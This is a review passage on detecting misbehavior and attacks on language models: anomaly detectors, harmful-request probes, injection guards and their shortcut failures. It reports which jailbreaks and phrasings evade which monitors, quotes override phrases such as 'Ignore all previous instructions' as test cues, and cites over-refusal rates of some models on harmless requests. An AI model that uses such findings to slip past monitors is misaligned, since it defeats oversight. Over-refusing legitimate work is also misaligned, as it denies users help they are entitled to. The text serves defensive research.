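Researchers have also studied whether a detector can notice that a model is reaching its answers in an unusual way. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed this approach, called *mechanistic anomaly detection*, in 2022. The detector learns what a model's internal activity looks like on trusted examples and flags departures from it, without any assumption about what might cause them.

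In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was "Bob". On addition problems, for example, a model prompted with "Bob" accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. Their detector combined the outputs of probes at every layer and measured the Mahalanobis distance from Alice's easy questions. It had to distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions, so the benign test cases were harder than anything in the reference data.

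The average AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.95, depending on probe type. Mallen and colleagues didn't set a threshold and noted that choosing one could be difficult when the detector has to accept truthful answers to questions harder than those it was fitted to.

A detector could also have reached these high AUROCs by flagging prompts without the name Alice, which every trusted example contained. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, replaced the two names with 16 "Alice-like" names that called for correct answers and 16 names that called for mistakes. They fitted detectors to easy questions with four of the Alice-like names and tested them on hard questions with 12 other names of each type. For Mahalanobis distance on Mistral 7B, the extra names made detection worse or no better on every dataset except modular addition, which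 suggests that the single benign name had made the original task too easy.

Johnston and colleagues tried many kinds of detector on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Among those fitted only to trusted data, the best average AUROC was 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Mahalanobis distance on activations reached 0.82 and 0.74. A method that also used the unlabeled test data scored 0.94 and 0.79, but it would be less useful for catching misbehavior the first time it occurs.

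These averages hide large differences between tasks. The following AUROCs are averages over the detectors for tasks on which both models had learned to behave differently for the two groups of names:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City population | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 0.49 | 0.53 |

No detector worked across all models and tasks. On city populations, the detectors did well on one model and no better than guessing on the other. Switching methods rarely helped, because the activation-based ones did well and badly on the same tasks. Across tasks and layers, the AUROCs of Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.99 with those of a method that counts SAE features never active in the trusted data.

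Two of the datasets accidentally included an extreme shift in benign data. In the population task, the correct answer was "yes" for all the easy trusted questions and "no" for all the hard ones. A dataset of science questions had almost the same reversal. On Mistral, the average AUROC was still 0.91 for populations but only 0.52 for science questions, so a large benign shift doesn't always ruin a detector. It's hard to conclude more, because the tasks also differ in what the model does wrong.

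The quirky models make mistakes on cue and have no intention to deceive. Deliberate deception could be easier or harder to detect this way. A developer would need to know in advance whether a detector will work on a particular model and task, and these experiments provide little basis for predicting that.

### A vision-language detector that accepted new benign prompts

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, report a much better result on unfamiliar benign data. Their detector monitors models that accept images as well as text. It has two stages:

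- At each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability that a prompt is unsafe. The classifiers learn from 100 pairs of safe and openly harmful prompts, none of which are jailbreaks.
- A small network called an autoencoder learns to reconstruct the resulting list of probabilities for 320 safe prompts, and its reconstruction error is the anomaly score.

The safe training prompts came from GQA, a set of questions about pictures, and the safe test prompts came from MM-Vet2, a more varied benchmark. Despite this change, the average AUROC over six kinds of jailbreak was between 0.97 and 0.98 on all three models.

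Liang and colleagues then scored benign questions about art, computer science and mathematics from MMMU, a collection of difficult questions with images. On the model LLaVA, the mean scores for the three subjects were 0.03, 0.10 and 0.11, compared with 0.10 for MM-Vet2 and 0.48 to 0.90 for the attacks. The pattern was similar on the other two models.

They give no false positive rate for MMMU, but their figures allow a rough estimate. They set each model's threshold so that 10% of a held-out sample of MM-Vet2 would exceed it. If the MMMU scores were normally distributed with the reported means and standard deviations, at most about 5% of the scores in any subject would exceed the threshold. For any distribution with those means and standard deviations, the share could not exceed 27%. By contrast, Chen and colleagues' uncalibrated detector flagged more than 60% of new benign examples on four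 of its six models.

The difference probably comes from the first stage. Chen and colleagues measure distance using features that are common in safe data, and many of those presumably reflect topic and format. Liang and colleagues first use classifiers trained on labeled examples to reduce each activation to an estimate of harmfulness, so an entirely unfamiliar mathematics problem can still look normal. Only their second stage, an autoencoder, is one-class. Removing the classifiers and giving the autoencoder raw activations hurt performance more than any of their other ablations.

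Another possible reason is that MMMU is an easy test for this detector. The safe training prompts are questions, while the harmful ones, from the AdvBench dataset, are mostly instructions. The classifiers may have learned partly to distinguish questions from instructions, which would help them accept MMMU's exam questions. One benign prompt that scored higher than an attack asked the model to write Python code for a figure like the one shown. Liang and colleagues attribute its high score to the complexity of the task, but the prompt is also an instruction. Testing the detector on harmless instructions from many fields would help separate the two explanations.

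A detector that discards everything except apparent harmfulness can miss harmful requests that are disguised. One of the six jailbreaks, MML, hides a harmful request in mirrored text and a scrambled list of words. At a threshold with a 1% false positive rate, the detector caught none of these attacks on any of the three models.

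## Tests of which surface cues prompt classifiers respond to

Researchers can test whether a classifier responds to a prompt's wording or to what the prompt asks for by changing one and keeping the other the same. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports both versions of this test on probes for harmful requests.

Each probe was trained on at most 500 prompts from one harmful dataset and at most 500 from one harmless dataset. The probe was a two-class support vector machine, which separates the classes by as wide a gap as possible. Its input was the model's last-layer activation at the prompt's last token. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

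Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers that only count words and short word sequences. These classifiers were between 84% and 100% accurate, mostly above 95%. Probes on first-layer activations, which the model has barely processed, reached 94% to 98%. Vocabulary is evidently enough to tell most of these datasets apart, so the probes' high accuracy is not evidence that they detect harm.

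### New benign prompts and new harmful prompts

To see how the probes handled unfamiliar prompts, Wang and colleagues trained them on Alpaca and one of two harmful sets, then tested them on three datasets they had not seen. Dolly is harmless, while HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful requests. The results cover seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters:

| Harmful training set | Dolly prompts flagged | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught |
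|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 12.4–20.8% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 4.8–11.0% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

Accuracy on the new benign set was only 4 to 21 points lower than on familiar data, but the probes missed most of the new harmful requests. In 5 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of the benign Dolly prompts than of the harmful AdvBench prompts.

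One possible reason is that ForbiddenQuestions contains questions, while Alpaca and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions. A probe that learned to treat questions as harmful and instructions as harmless would do very well in training and then miss nearly all of AdvBench.

### Harmless text in a harmful form

For the "cleaned" test, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless while keeping its grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They trained probes on the original harmful prompts and harmless prompts from either Alpaca or Dolly, then tested them on the cleaned versions. Accuracy was 63 to 91 points lower than on the originals. Every cleaned prompt is supposed to be harmless, so the probes flagged 63% to 92% of them as harmful.

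GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts without changing their meaning, and most of the false alarms disappeared:

| Model | Harmful set | Cleaned prompts flagged | Cleaned and reworded prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 76% | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 76% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 79% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 79% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 74% | 0.2% |
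| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 64% | 0% |

The reworded prompts and the Dolly prompts in the earlier test were just as new to the probes as the cleaned prompts. Benign text that was merely new caused far fewer false alarms than benign text in the form of a harmful request.

Alarming words also caused false positives. XSTest has 250 safe prompts, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program), and 200 unsafe ones, many with the same alarming words. Wang and colleagues report that their probes flagged 40% to 80% of the safe prompts.

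That figure depends heavily on how the probe is built and where its threshold is set. *The Entanglement Wall* used probes fitted to 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts, with thresholds set to catch about 95% of AdvBench requests. These probes flagged at most 1.2% of the same 250 prompts, but they flagged 69% to 99% of harmless requests written to match harmful ones in topic and phrasing.

### How a shortcut forms

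Suppose every harmful training prompt begins with "How to" and no harmless one does. The form then separates the classes perfectly, and so does the harm. Let f stand for the form and h for the harm, and suppose the form shows up twice as strongly in the activations, so that f is 2 or 0 while h is 1 or 0. The boundary with the widest gap between the classes is where this score is zero:

score = 0.8f + 0.4h − 1.

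The probe flags a prompt if its score is positive:

| Prompt | f | h | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "How to make a bomb" | 2 | 1 | 1.0 | Yes |
| An ordinary harmless instruction | 0 | 0 | −1.0 | No |
| "How to make a bread" | 2 | 0 | 0.6 | Yes |
| A request for bomb instructions in another form | 0 | 1 | −0.6 | No |

The first two rows are the training data, and the probe classifies both correctly. It also accepts new benign prompts without the form, such as most of those in Dolly. But training gives the stronger cue the larger weight, whether or not that cue is related to harm, so the probe flags harmless prompts with the form and misses harmful ones without it. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern.

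Adding one harmless "How to" prompt to the training data changes the widest-gap boundary to 2h − 1 = 0, which ignores the form.

*Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) explains shortcuts in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. In this account, a classifier can learn a shortcut when a surface feature reveals much more about the label than the prompt's intent does. This can't literally happen if the labels are accurate, because intent then fully determines the label. In the example above, form and harm are equally informative, and the classifier learns the shortcut because form is easier to detect.

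Li, Yu and colleagues tested individual cues in language models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection. These models answer or refuse prompts themselves rather than serving as separate detectors, but their training also uses examples labeled as benign or attack. In many such datasets, the attack comes late in the prompt. To test the effect of position, the researchers put two harmless exam questions into one prompt and counted refusals for each. With a defense called StruQ, Llama 3 refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second. Without the defense, it refused 0.5% and 4%. Inserting a single word common in attacks, such as "override", also raised false refusals by up to 50%, while a comparable technical word had no such effect.

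### Trigger words and injection guards

Many systems screen prompts with small text classifiers, often called guards, which process the words directly and need no access to another model's activations. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, built a test of false alarms for guards against prompt injection. They looked for words that rank much higher by frequency in attacks than in benign text, then had GPT-4o-mini write 339 harmless sentences, each containing one, two or three of these words. The resulting test set is called NotInject. They compared it with ordinary benign text and real attacks:

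| Detector | Ordinary benign text flagged | NotInject flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 73% | 99% | 97% |
| Deepset | 66% | 95% | 92% |
| Fmops | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 14% | 43% | 49% |
| LakeraGuard | 9% | 12% | 53% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 9% | 13% | 79% |

PromptGuard, Deepset and Fmops also flag most ordinary text, so trigger words explain only part of their false positives. ProtectAI v2 shows the effect of trigger words more clearly, since its false positive rate triples on NotInject.

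Li and Liu trained a guard on about 61,000 benign examples, and it still flagged 36% of NotInject. They then fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time, to find the ones it classified as attacks. After they retrained it with only 1,000 additional harmless sentences containing those tokens, it flagged 13%.

More recent guards for harmful content do much better on NotInject. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, found false positive rates between 0% and 11%. Granite Guardian had the highest rates, rising from 2% with one trigger word to 11% with three. But these guards mainly detect harmful content, so words such as "ignore" should have little effect on their output.

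PHTest is a fairer test for these classifiers. It contains harmless prompts with dangerous-sounding wording, such as a question about killing a mosquito. The 13 guards that Lek and colleagues tested flagged between 2% and 72% of these prompts. ShieldGemma 27B had the lowest rate, probably because it flags very little in general. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and TPR, was only 0.36 across datasets, most of which contain both safe and unsafe cases. WildGuard's average was 0.85, but it flagged 23% of the PHTest prompts.

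Some detectors handle trigger words well. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), the tested models together raised only one false alarm on a set of 50 harmless security and coding questions containing words such as "ignore" and "password". With only 50 questions, though, a model that raised no false alarms could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of almost 6%.

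### Contracts that look like attacks

NotInject's sentences are artificial, but ordinary legal contracts are full of similar language because they tell people what they must do and often override other provisions. Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026), in *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, ran eleven injection guards on 510 public contracts. Two guards flagged every contract, another flagged 78% and a fourth flagged 43%. The other seven flagged between 0% and 12%. The high rates are partly due to the scoring, which counts a contract as flagged if any of its chunks is flagged.

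To find out which cues mattered, Heimann and colleagues wrote 504 sentences that varied what an instruction asked for separately from how it was worded. Five of the six kinds of instruction would corrupt an automated contract review, and the sixth was harmless. A guard that responded to an instruction's purpose would flag the five corrupting kinds far more often than the harmless one. The difference in flagging rates was between −4 and 14 percentage points for ten of the eleven guards, and 28 points for the best one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had a difference of 98 points when given a prompt describing what to look for.

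Wording had a much larger effect on many of the guards. Adding "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof," to the start of a sentence raised ProtectAI v2's average score by 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, as much as adding "Ignore all previous instructions." did. Two other guards, Deepset and DistilBERT, flagged nearly any contract passage once it reached about 24 tokens, which is much shorter than most legal sentences.

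### Refusals by the language models themselves

Large language models also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, though they seldom refuse ordinary requests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives refusal rates of 2.3% to 4.3% for three open models on 100,000 prompts from real chatbot users, and some of those prompts may have deserved a refusal. *RefusalBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless biology research prompts 92% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 42% of the time. These rates come from only 12 prompts, each tried five times, so they are a rough guide to biology requests in general.

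### Whether the cleaned test is fair to probes

The cleaned test seems a fair test of detectors built from sets such as AdvBench and Alpaca, because real users ask harmless questions in the form of harmful ones. It is a less fair test of what a probe could learn. In the worked example, the boundary that ignores form also classifies all the original training data correctly, so nothing in that data shows that a recipe request is harmless.

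Wang and colleagues reply, in effect, that the language models can distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. When they asked three models whether prompts were harmful, accuracy was between 96.5% and 100%. But they asked only about prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, not the cleaned or XSTest prompts, so we can't tell whether the models would pass the tests that the probes failed.

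Another possible flaw is that some cleaned prompts may be nonsense or still sound harmful. GPT-4o was instructed to use harmless words that sound or look like the originals, and one example in the instructions turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes". The paper describes no check of whether the cleaned prompts are harmless. Rewording them could have removed some of their oddness along with their original form. Rewording the harmful prompts too would have been a useful control. If the probes had also stopped flagging those, it would be clearer that they respond to form and not to harm.

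Probes can learn more than vocabulary from a small dataset if the words don't give away the label. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, which has only 450 prompts but uses alarming words in both classes. The probes had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.93 on types of prompt left out of training, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that used only the text.

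The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, a test of excessive refusal, where the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the classifier scored 0.64. Tsatsos found that the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in OR-Bench and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, although both sets were new to them. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so a few of its "harmless" prompts may be mislabeled, but probably not enough to explain the gap between the two sets.

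Closely matched training data helps further, but it doesn't guarantee that a probe has learned to recognize harm. *The Entanglement Wall* trained probes on pairs of harmful and harmless requests matched by hand for topic and phrasing, and the probes reached AUROCs of at least 0.98 on held-out pairs. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.955 after training on the same pairs, so the harmful and harmless requests still differed in vocabulary.

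## Tests on unseen datasets and the record of domain generalization

Matched pairs can show that a detector relies on a particular cue, but someone has to suspect the cue first. Testing the detector on an entire dataset left out of training doesn't require that suspicion. This test comes from research on *domain generalization*, which aims to train a model on several sources of data, called *domains*, so that it works on new ones. For example, a classifier might be trained to recognize animals in photographs, paintings and sketches, then tested on cartoons. For a misbehavior detector, each collection of prompts can count as a domain.

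### How much error to expect in a new domain

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on a classifier's error in a new domain. If a classifier h from a class H learns from domain S and then meets domain T,

error_T(h) ≤ error_S(h) + ½·d(S, T) + λ.

The distance d measures how much the domains S and T differ with respect to the classifiers in H. Two classifiers may disagree on a larger share of one domain than of the other, and ½·d is the largest such difference across all pairs in H. The term λ is the lowest sum of errors on S and T that a single classifier in H can achieve. A further term, for the error in estimating d from a sample, shrinks as the sample grows.

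Suppose a probe misclassifies 2% of its training domain, ½·d is 10%, and the best single probe for both domains misclassifies 1% of each. The first probe's error in the new domain is then at most 2% + 10% + 2% = 14%.

Developers can estimate a closely related distance without labels by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. If a linear rule separates them perfectly, ½·d for linear probes reaches its maximum of 1, and the bound allows any error rate. The probe may still be accurate, because a domain can be easy to recognize and also easy to classify.

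### Features that look the same everywhere

One response to the bound is to make d smaller by learning *invariant features*, which have similar distributions in every domain. Domain-adversarial training trains one network to produce features from which a second network, trained alongside it, cannot predict the domain. CORAL matches the features' means and covariances across domains. Invariant risk minimization instead seeks features for which the same linear classifier is best in every training domain.

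*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows with a simple example that making domains look alike can increase error on new data. Training inputs lie between −1 and 0, and their correct label is 1 above −½ and 0 otherwise. New inputs lie between 1 and 2, and their correct label is 1 below 1½ and 0 otherwise. A rule that assigns 1 only between −½ and 1½ is right in both domains. Adding 1 to the training inputs and subtracting 1 from the new ones makes the two distributions identical, but matching inputs now have opposite labels, so any rule that is right about every training input is wrong about every new one. The transformation reduces d in the bound to 0 but raises λ from 0 to 1.

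They also prove that when the labels have different proportions in the two domains, aligning the domains' features more closely can force a higher total error. The extreme case matters for misbehavior detectors because many prompt datasets contain only attacks or only benign text. If the features have the same distribution in an all-attack dataset and an all-benign one, any rule based on those features flags the same share q of each. It misses 1 − q of the attacks and wrongly flags q of the benign prompts, so the two error rates add up to 100%.

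### Ordinary training is hard to beat

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) compared eight specialized methods with ordinary training, which pools the data from all the training domains and minimizes the average error. They used seven image datasets, held out one domain at a time for testing, tuned every method the same way and trained 45,900 networks. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on unseen domains, and the specialized methods averaged between 65.5% and 67.2%.

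The choice of unseen domain affected accuracy much more than the choice of method. On one dataset, models trained in the ordinary way correctly classified 97.8% of unseen photographs but only 78.0% of unseen cartoons.

The researchers also found that invariant risk minimization could help if they tuned it on the unseen domain. On a set of colored digits where the link between color and label changes from domain to domain, it then reached 70.2% accuracy, against 58.5% for ordinary training. When they tuned both methods on the training domains alone, invariant risk minimization reached 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. Apparently, they couldn't tell from the training data which settings would stop the model from relying on color.

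The finding has held up fairly well. *ERM++* (2023) reports that ordinary training, when tuned more carefully, beat all recent specialized methods on the same benchmark. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites similar results on other benchmarks and calls the success of simple pooling a persistent puzzle.

The largest recent comparison had more mixed results. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine signals such as video, sound and text. The best specialized method beat ordinary training by only one point in sentiment analysis, but by eight points in diagnosing motor faults (78.2% versus 69.9%). The researchers call the gains marginal, which seems too harsh for the motor result. But no method was best on every task, and one that did very well on kitchen videos came last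 on motor faults. Networks trained on the new motor conditions reached 99.9%, so the best method closed only about a quarter of the gap between ordinary training and that score.

Large pretrained models may generalize less well than they appear to. According to *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025), the domains in standard benchmarks are poorly separated, and large models may already have seen similar images. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) tested the second explanation on CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. Versions trained only on natural images did much worse on artistic renditions than versions also trained on renditions, so much of CLIP's apparent ability to handle new styles came from having seen those styles in training.

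### Leaving out one prompt dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) ran the leave-one-out test on probes for malicious prompts, using 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts included harmful requests, jailbreaks, planted instructions and attempts to extract a password. For this test, Fomin merged a small password dataset into a much larger one, which left six datasets with only malicious prompts, five with only benign prompts and six with both.

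The main probe was a logistic regression on the activation at the last token of the user's message. Fomin first evaluated it with ordinary cross-validation, which splits the pooled prompts into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth. Every dataset then appears in both training and testing. In the second evaluation, the probe never saw any prompt from the dataset used to test it. The AUROCs were:

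| Model | Cross-validation | Dataset left out | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

When a dataset was left out of training, the share of malicious–benign pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order rose from 0.4% to 8.8% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The 70-billion-parameter model did no better (AUC 0.910).

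Part of the gap may come from how Fomin calculated it. Leaving out each of 17 datasets in turn produces 17 probes, and the AUROC in the table pools their scores, although some probes may give generally higher scores than others. The best threshold for a single dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73. But accuracy within individual datasets also fell. On jayavibhav, a mixed dataset, the probe classified about 94.5% of test prompts correctly after training on other prompts from the same source, and about 69.1% without that training. On safeguard, another mixed dataset, accuracy fell only from 97.9% to 96.7%.

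The probe's detection rates on unseen attacks varied widely, even for attacks of the same general kind. It caught 91% of the harmful requests in AdvBench but 43% of those in HarmBench. It caught 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which plants instructions in the output of software tools, but the same kind of probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

### False alarms depend on the unseen benign data

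The five purely benign datasets allow a direct measurement of false alarms on unfamiliar text. Fomin gives results for the main probe, for a probe on SAE features, and for a detector that compares Mahalanobis distances to the average malicious and benign activations. All three use Llama-3.1-8B, and the false positive rates were:

| Unseen dataset | Content | Main probe | SAE probe | Mahalanobis distance |
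|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Instructions | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| OpenOrca | Instructions | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| softAge | Prompt-engineering examples | 4.9% | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| 10k_prompts | Varied prompts | 7.6% | 10.9% | 4.5% |
| Enron | Emails | 17.4% | 14.3% | 7.3% |

The main probe flagged Enron emails more than 40 times as often as Dolly prompts, and the datasets rank in the same order by flag rate for all three detectors. The Mahalanobis detector raised fewer false alarms, but it caught only 34% of the attacks in LLMail, a dataset of malicious emails, while the main probe caught 71%.

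When the main probe's training data included other Enron emails, its false positive rate on Enron was only 0.8%, so a linear probe can learn to recognize harmless emails. A likely explanation for the high rate without Enron is that most of the emails left in the training data were attacks. LLMail contains nearly 10,000 malicious emails, and about 95% of the examples in BIPIA, which plants instructions in emails, code and tables, are malicious too. The probe may have learned to treat emails as suspicious. Fomin doesn't test this explanation, but a researcher could do so by leaving out LLMail and BIPIA along with Enron. If false alarms fell, the probe had probably learned to associate emails with attacks, but if they stayed high, the more likely cause would be that Enron emails are unlike the training data.

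Dolly, by contrast, resembles other instruction sets that stayed in the training data. Fomin also found that 10.5% of the prompts had exact duplicates in other datasets, all of them benign, so some "unseen" prompts were not entirely new. Removing all five benign datasets at once raised the false positive rate on them from 5.8% to 9.5%. The increase was fairly modest, probably because the mixed datasets still supplied about 15,000 benign prompts.

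Dolly seems to be a poor stand-in for real traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds on Dolly that were too low for real users, so linear probes flagged 12% to 20% of ToxicChat, one of the two real-user collections, instead of the intended 5%. Thresholds set on one real-user collection worked better on the other. Smaller calibration sets don't explain the difference, because thresholds set on equally small samples of ToxicChat also produced fewer false alarms.

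### Why single-class datasets invite shortcuts

If every prompt in a dataset is malicious, anything that identifies the dataset, such as a fixed system prompt, a subject line or a style of punctuation, also predicts the label. In Fomin's collection, a detector using only each prompt's source dataset, and always predicting that dataset's more common label, would be right about 90% of the time.

Fomin trained a classifier to identify which of 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time using SAE features and 89.1% using final-layer activations, compared with 5.6% for random guessing. Because linear rules can separate the datasets this well, Ben-David and colleagues' bound probably guarantees almost nothing here.

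To find features whose usefulness depends on a particular dataset, Fomin defines *coefficient retention*. Let w_j be the weight of SAE feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and let w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ be its weight after leaving out dataset i. The feature's retention is

r_j = minᵢ ( w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j ).

A feature's retention is its lowest weight when any one dataset is left out, divided by its weight with all the datasets. If the weight falls from 2.0 to 0.06 without one dataset, for example, retention is 0.03. Fomin counts a feature as a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama and 22 (44%) on Gemma. These shares depend heavily on the cutoff. On Llama, the share would be 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 and 56% with one of 0.7.

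Single-class datasets accounted for most of Llama's shortcuts. Six of the 14 features were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones. Checking only which features are more common in attacks would have made these six look like good evidence of an attack.

A feature with low retention can still be a good clue. A feature that responds to a real kind of attack will lose its weight if only one dataset contains that kind. Its weight can also move to a similar feature when the training data changes.

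Mixed datasets alone do not solve the problem. On the mixed datasets other than BIPIA, which is nearly all malicious, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower on average when the probe had not trained on the dataset being tested.

### Seven attempted repairs

Fomin tried six repairs on Llama and one on Gemma. The changes are in accuracy on unseen datasets:

| Repair | How it works | Change, points |
|---|---|---|
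| Domain-adversarial training | Learns features that hide the dataset from a second network | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | Removes the 16 directions that best identify datasets | −1.75 |
| Full reweighting | Gives each dataset the same total weight | −1.0 |
| Partial reweighting | Reduces the influence of large datasets less strongly | −0.5 |
| Category reweighting | Balances kinds of attack instead of datasets | −0.8 |
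| Class balancing | Balances malicious and benign prompts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
| Removing shortcuts (Gemma) | Sets the 22 shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None of these comes close to making up for the performance lost on an unseen dataset. The averages also hide large gains and losses on individual datasets. Subspace projection raised accuracy on LLMail by 21 points and lowered it on InjecAgent by 34. Domain-adversarial training improved results on BIPIA by 13 points but lowered them on the password attacks by 9, and Fomin found no settings that were both better overall and stable across runs. Because so many of the datasets contain only one class, Zhao and colleagues' result gives good reason to expect that hiding the dataset's identity will harm detection.

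Subspace projection seems to have removed useful information along with the dataset cues. Removing 16 random directions changed accuracy by only 0.02 points on average. Fomin also found that 9.2% of the probe's weight vector, measured by its norm, lay within the 16 dataset-identifying directions, compared with 0.4% for random directions. So the directions that identify datasets overlap somewhat with those the probe uses to recognize attacks.

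Fomin does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. Removing all 14 from the Llama probe changed its AUROC by only 0.1 points, and Fomin suggests that other features made up for the loss. The gap may also arise because the unseen datasets contain attacks and benign text that the training data didn't cover, which would call for different data more than for a method of removing shortcuts. In their test on new datasets, Wang and colleagues used only Alpaca as benign training data, and their probes flagged 5% to 21% of Dolly. Fomin's probe, which was trained on a broader mix, flagged 0.4%. The probes differ in other ways, but the comparison is consistent with narrow training data causing the gap.

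### Ready-made guards and prompted judges

Fomin also compared the Llama probe with PromptGuard 2, a small text classifier for jailbreaks and prompt injection, LlamaGuard, which mainly detects harmful content, and Llama-3.1-8B itself as a judge. For each comparison, Fomin adjusted the probe's threshold to match the other detector's false positive rate. The detection rates were:

| Detector | FPR | Harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Injection through outside text | Password extraction |
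|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.4% | 36.7% | 48.5% | 37.3% | 100.0% |
| Probe | 0.4% | 45.8% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 11.5% |
| LlamaGuard | 3.0% | 97.4% | 28.9% | 27.4% | 15.2% |
| Probe | 3.0% | 63.9% | 55.6% | 60.4% | 54.1% |
| Llama as judge | 4.4% | 85.8% | 60.0% | 7.1% | 31.8% |
| Probe | 4.4% | 67.0% | 62.7% | 64.9% | 63.4% |

At matched false positive rates, the probe caught more injections through outside text than LlamaGuard and the judge did. Fomin says it leads all three guards, but PromptGuard 2 caught almost twice as many of these attacks as the probe at a 0.4% false positive rate. The comparison may favor the guards, since Fomin could leave a dataset out of the probe's training but not out of theirs.

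Two other guards performed poorly in opposite ways. ProtectAI v2 flagged 4.2% of benign prompts but caught only 8% of injections through outside text and none of the harmful requests. Deepset caught nearly everything but flagged 82.4% of benign prompts.

The judge's results depended heavily on the wording of its instructions. Fomin tried four versions on 10,054 prompts:

| Instructions to the judge | Injections caught | Benign prompts flagged |
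|---|---|---|
| Basic request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mentions injection through outside text | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Includes three examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Assigns the role of security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

With the security-analyst wording, the judge flagged 40.6% of OpenOrca and 91.1% of BIPIA's benign emails, errors that are easy to miss when the benign data isn't broken down by source. By comparison, the probe caught 68.2% of the injections at a false positive rate of 3.4%.

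### Training on the right kind of input

Emails and instructions are still quite different from what a detector sees inside an agent, where much of the text is the output of software tools. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, created benign test data of this kind by running the correct tool calls for two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, with no attacker and no language model involved. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Liu tested fifteen guards on these outputs, on ordinary text and on attacks. Five of them illustrate the range of results, with the detection rates measured at a false positive rate of 1% on each benchmark:

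| Guard | Ordinary text flagged | AgentDojo outputs flagged | τ-bench outputs flagged | AgentDojo attacks caught | τ-bench attacks caught | BIPIA attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 3.8% | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |
| PIGuard | 9.4% | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Prismor | 57.7% | 6.5% | 46.2% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
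| Horizon-Labs | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |

False alarms on ordinary text did not predict false alarms on tool outputs. PIGuard gave its highest possible score to a message that said only that a password had been updated. An agent that stopped whenever PIGuard flagged something would fail 60% of AgentDojo's harmless tasks.

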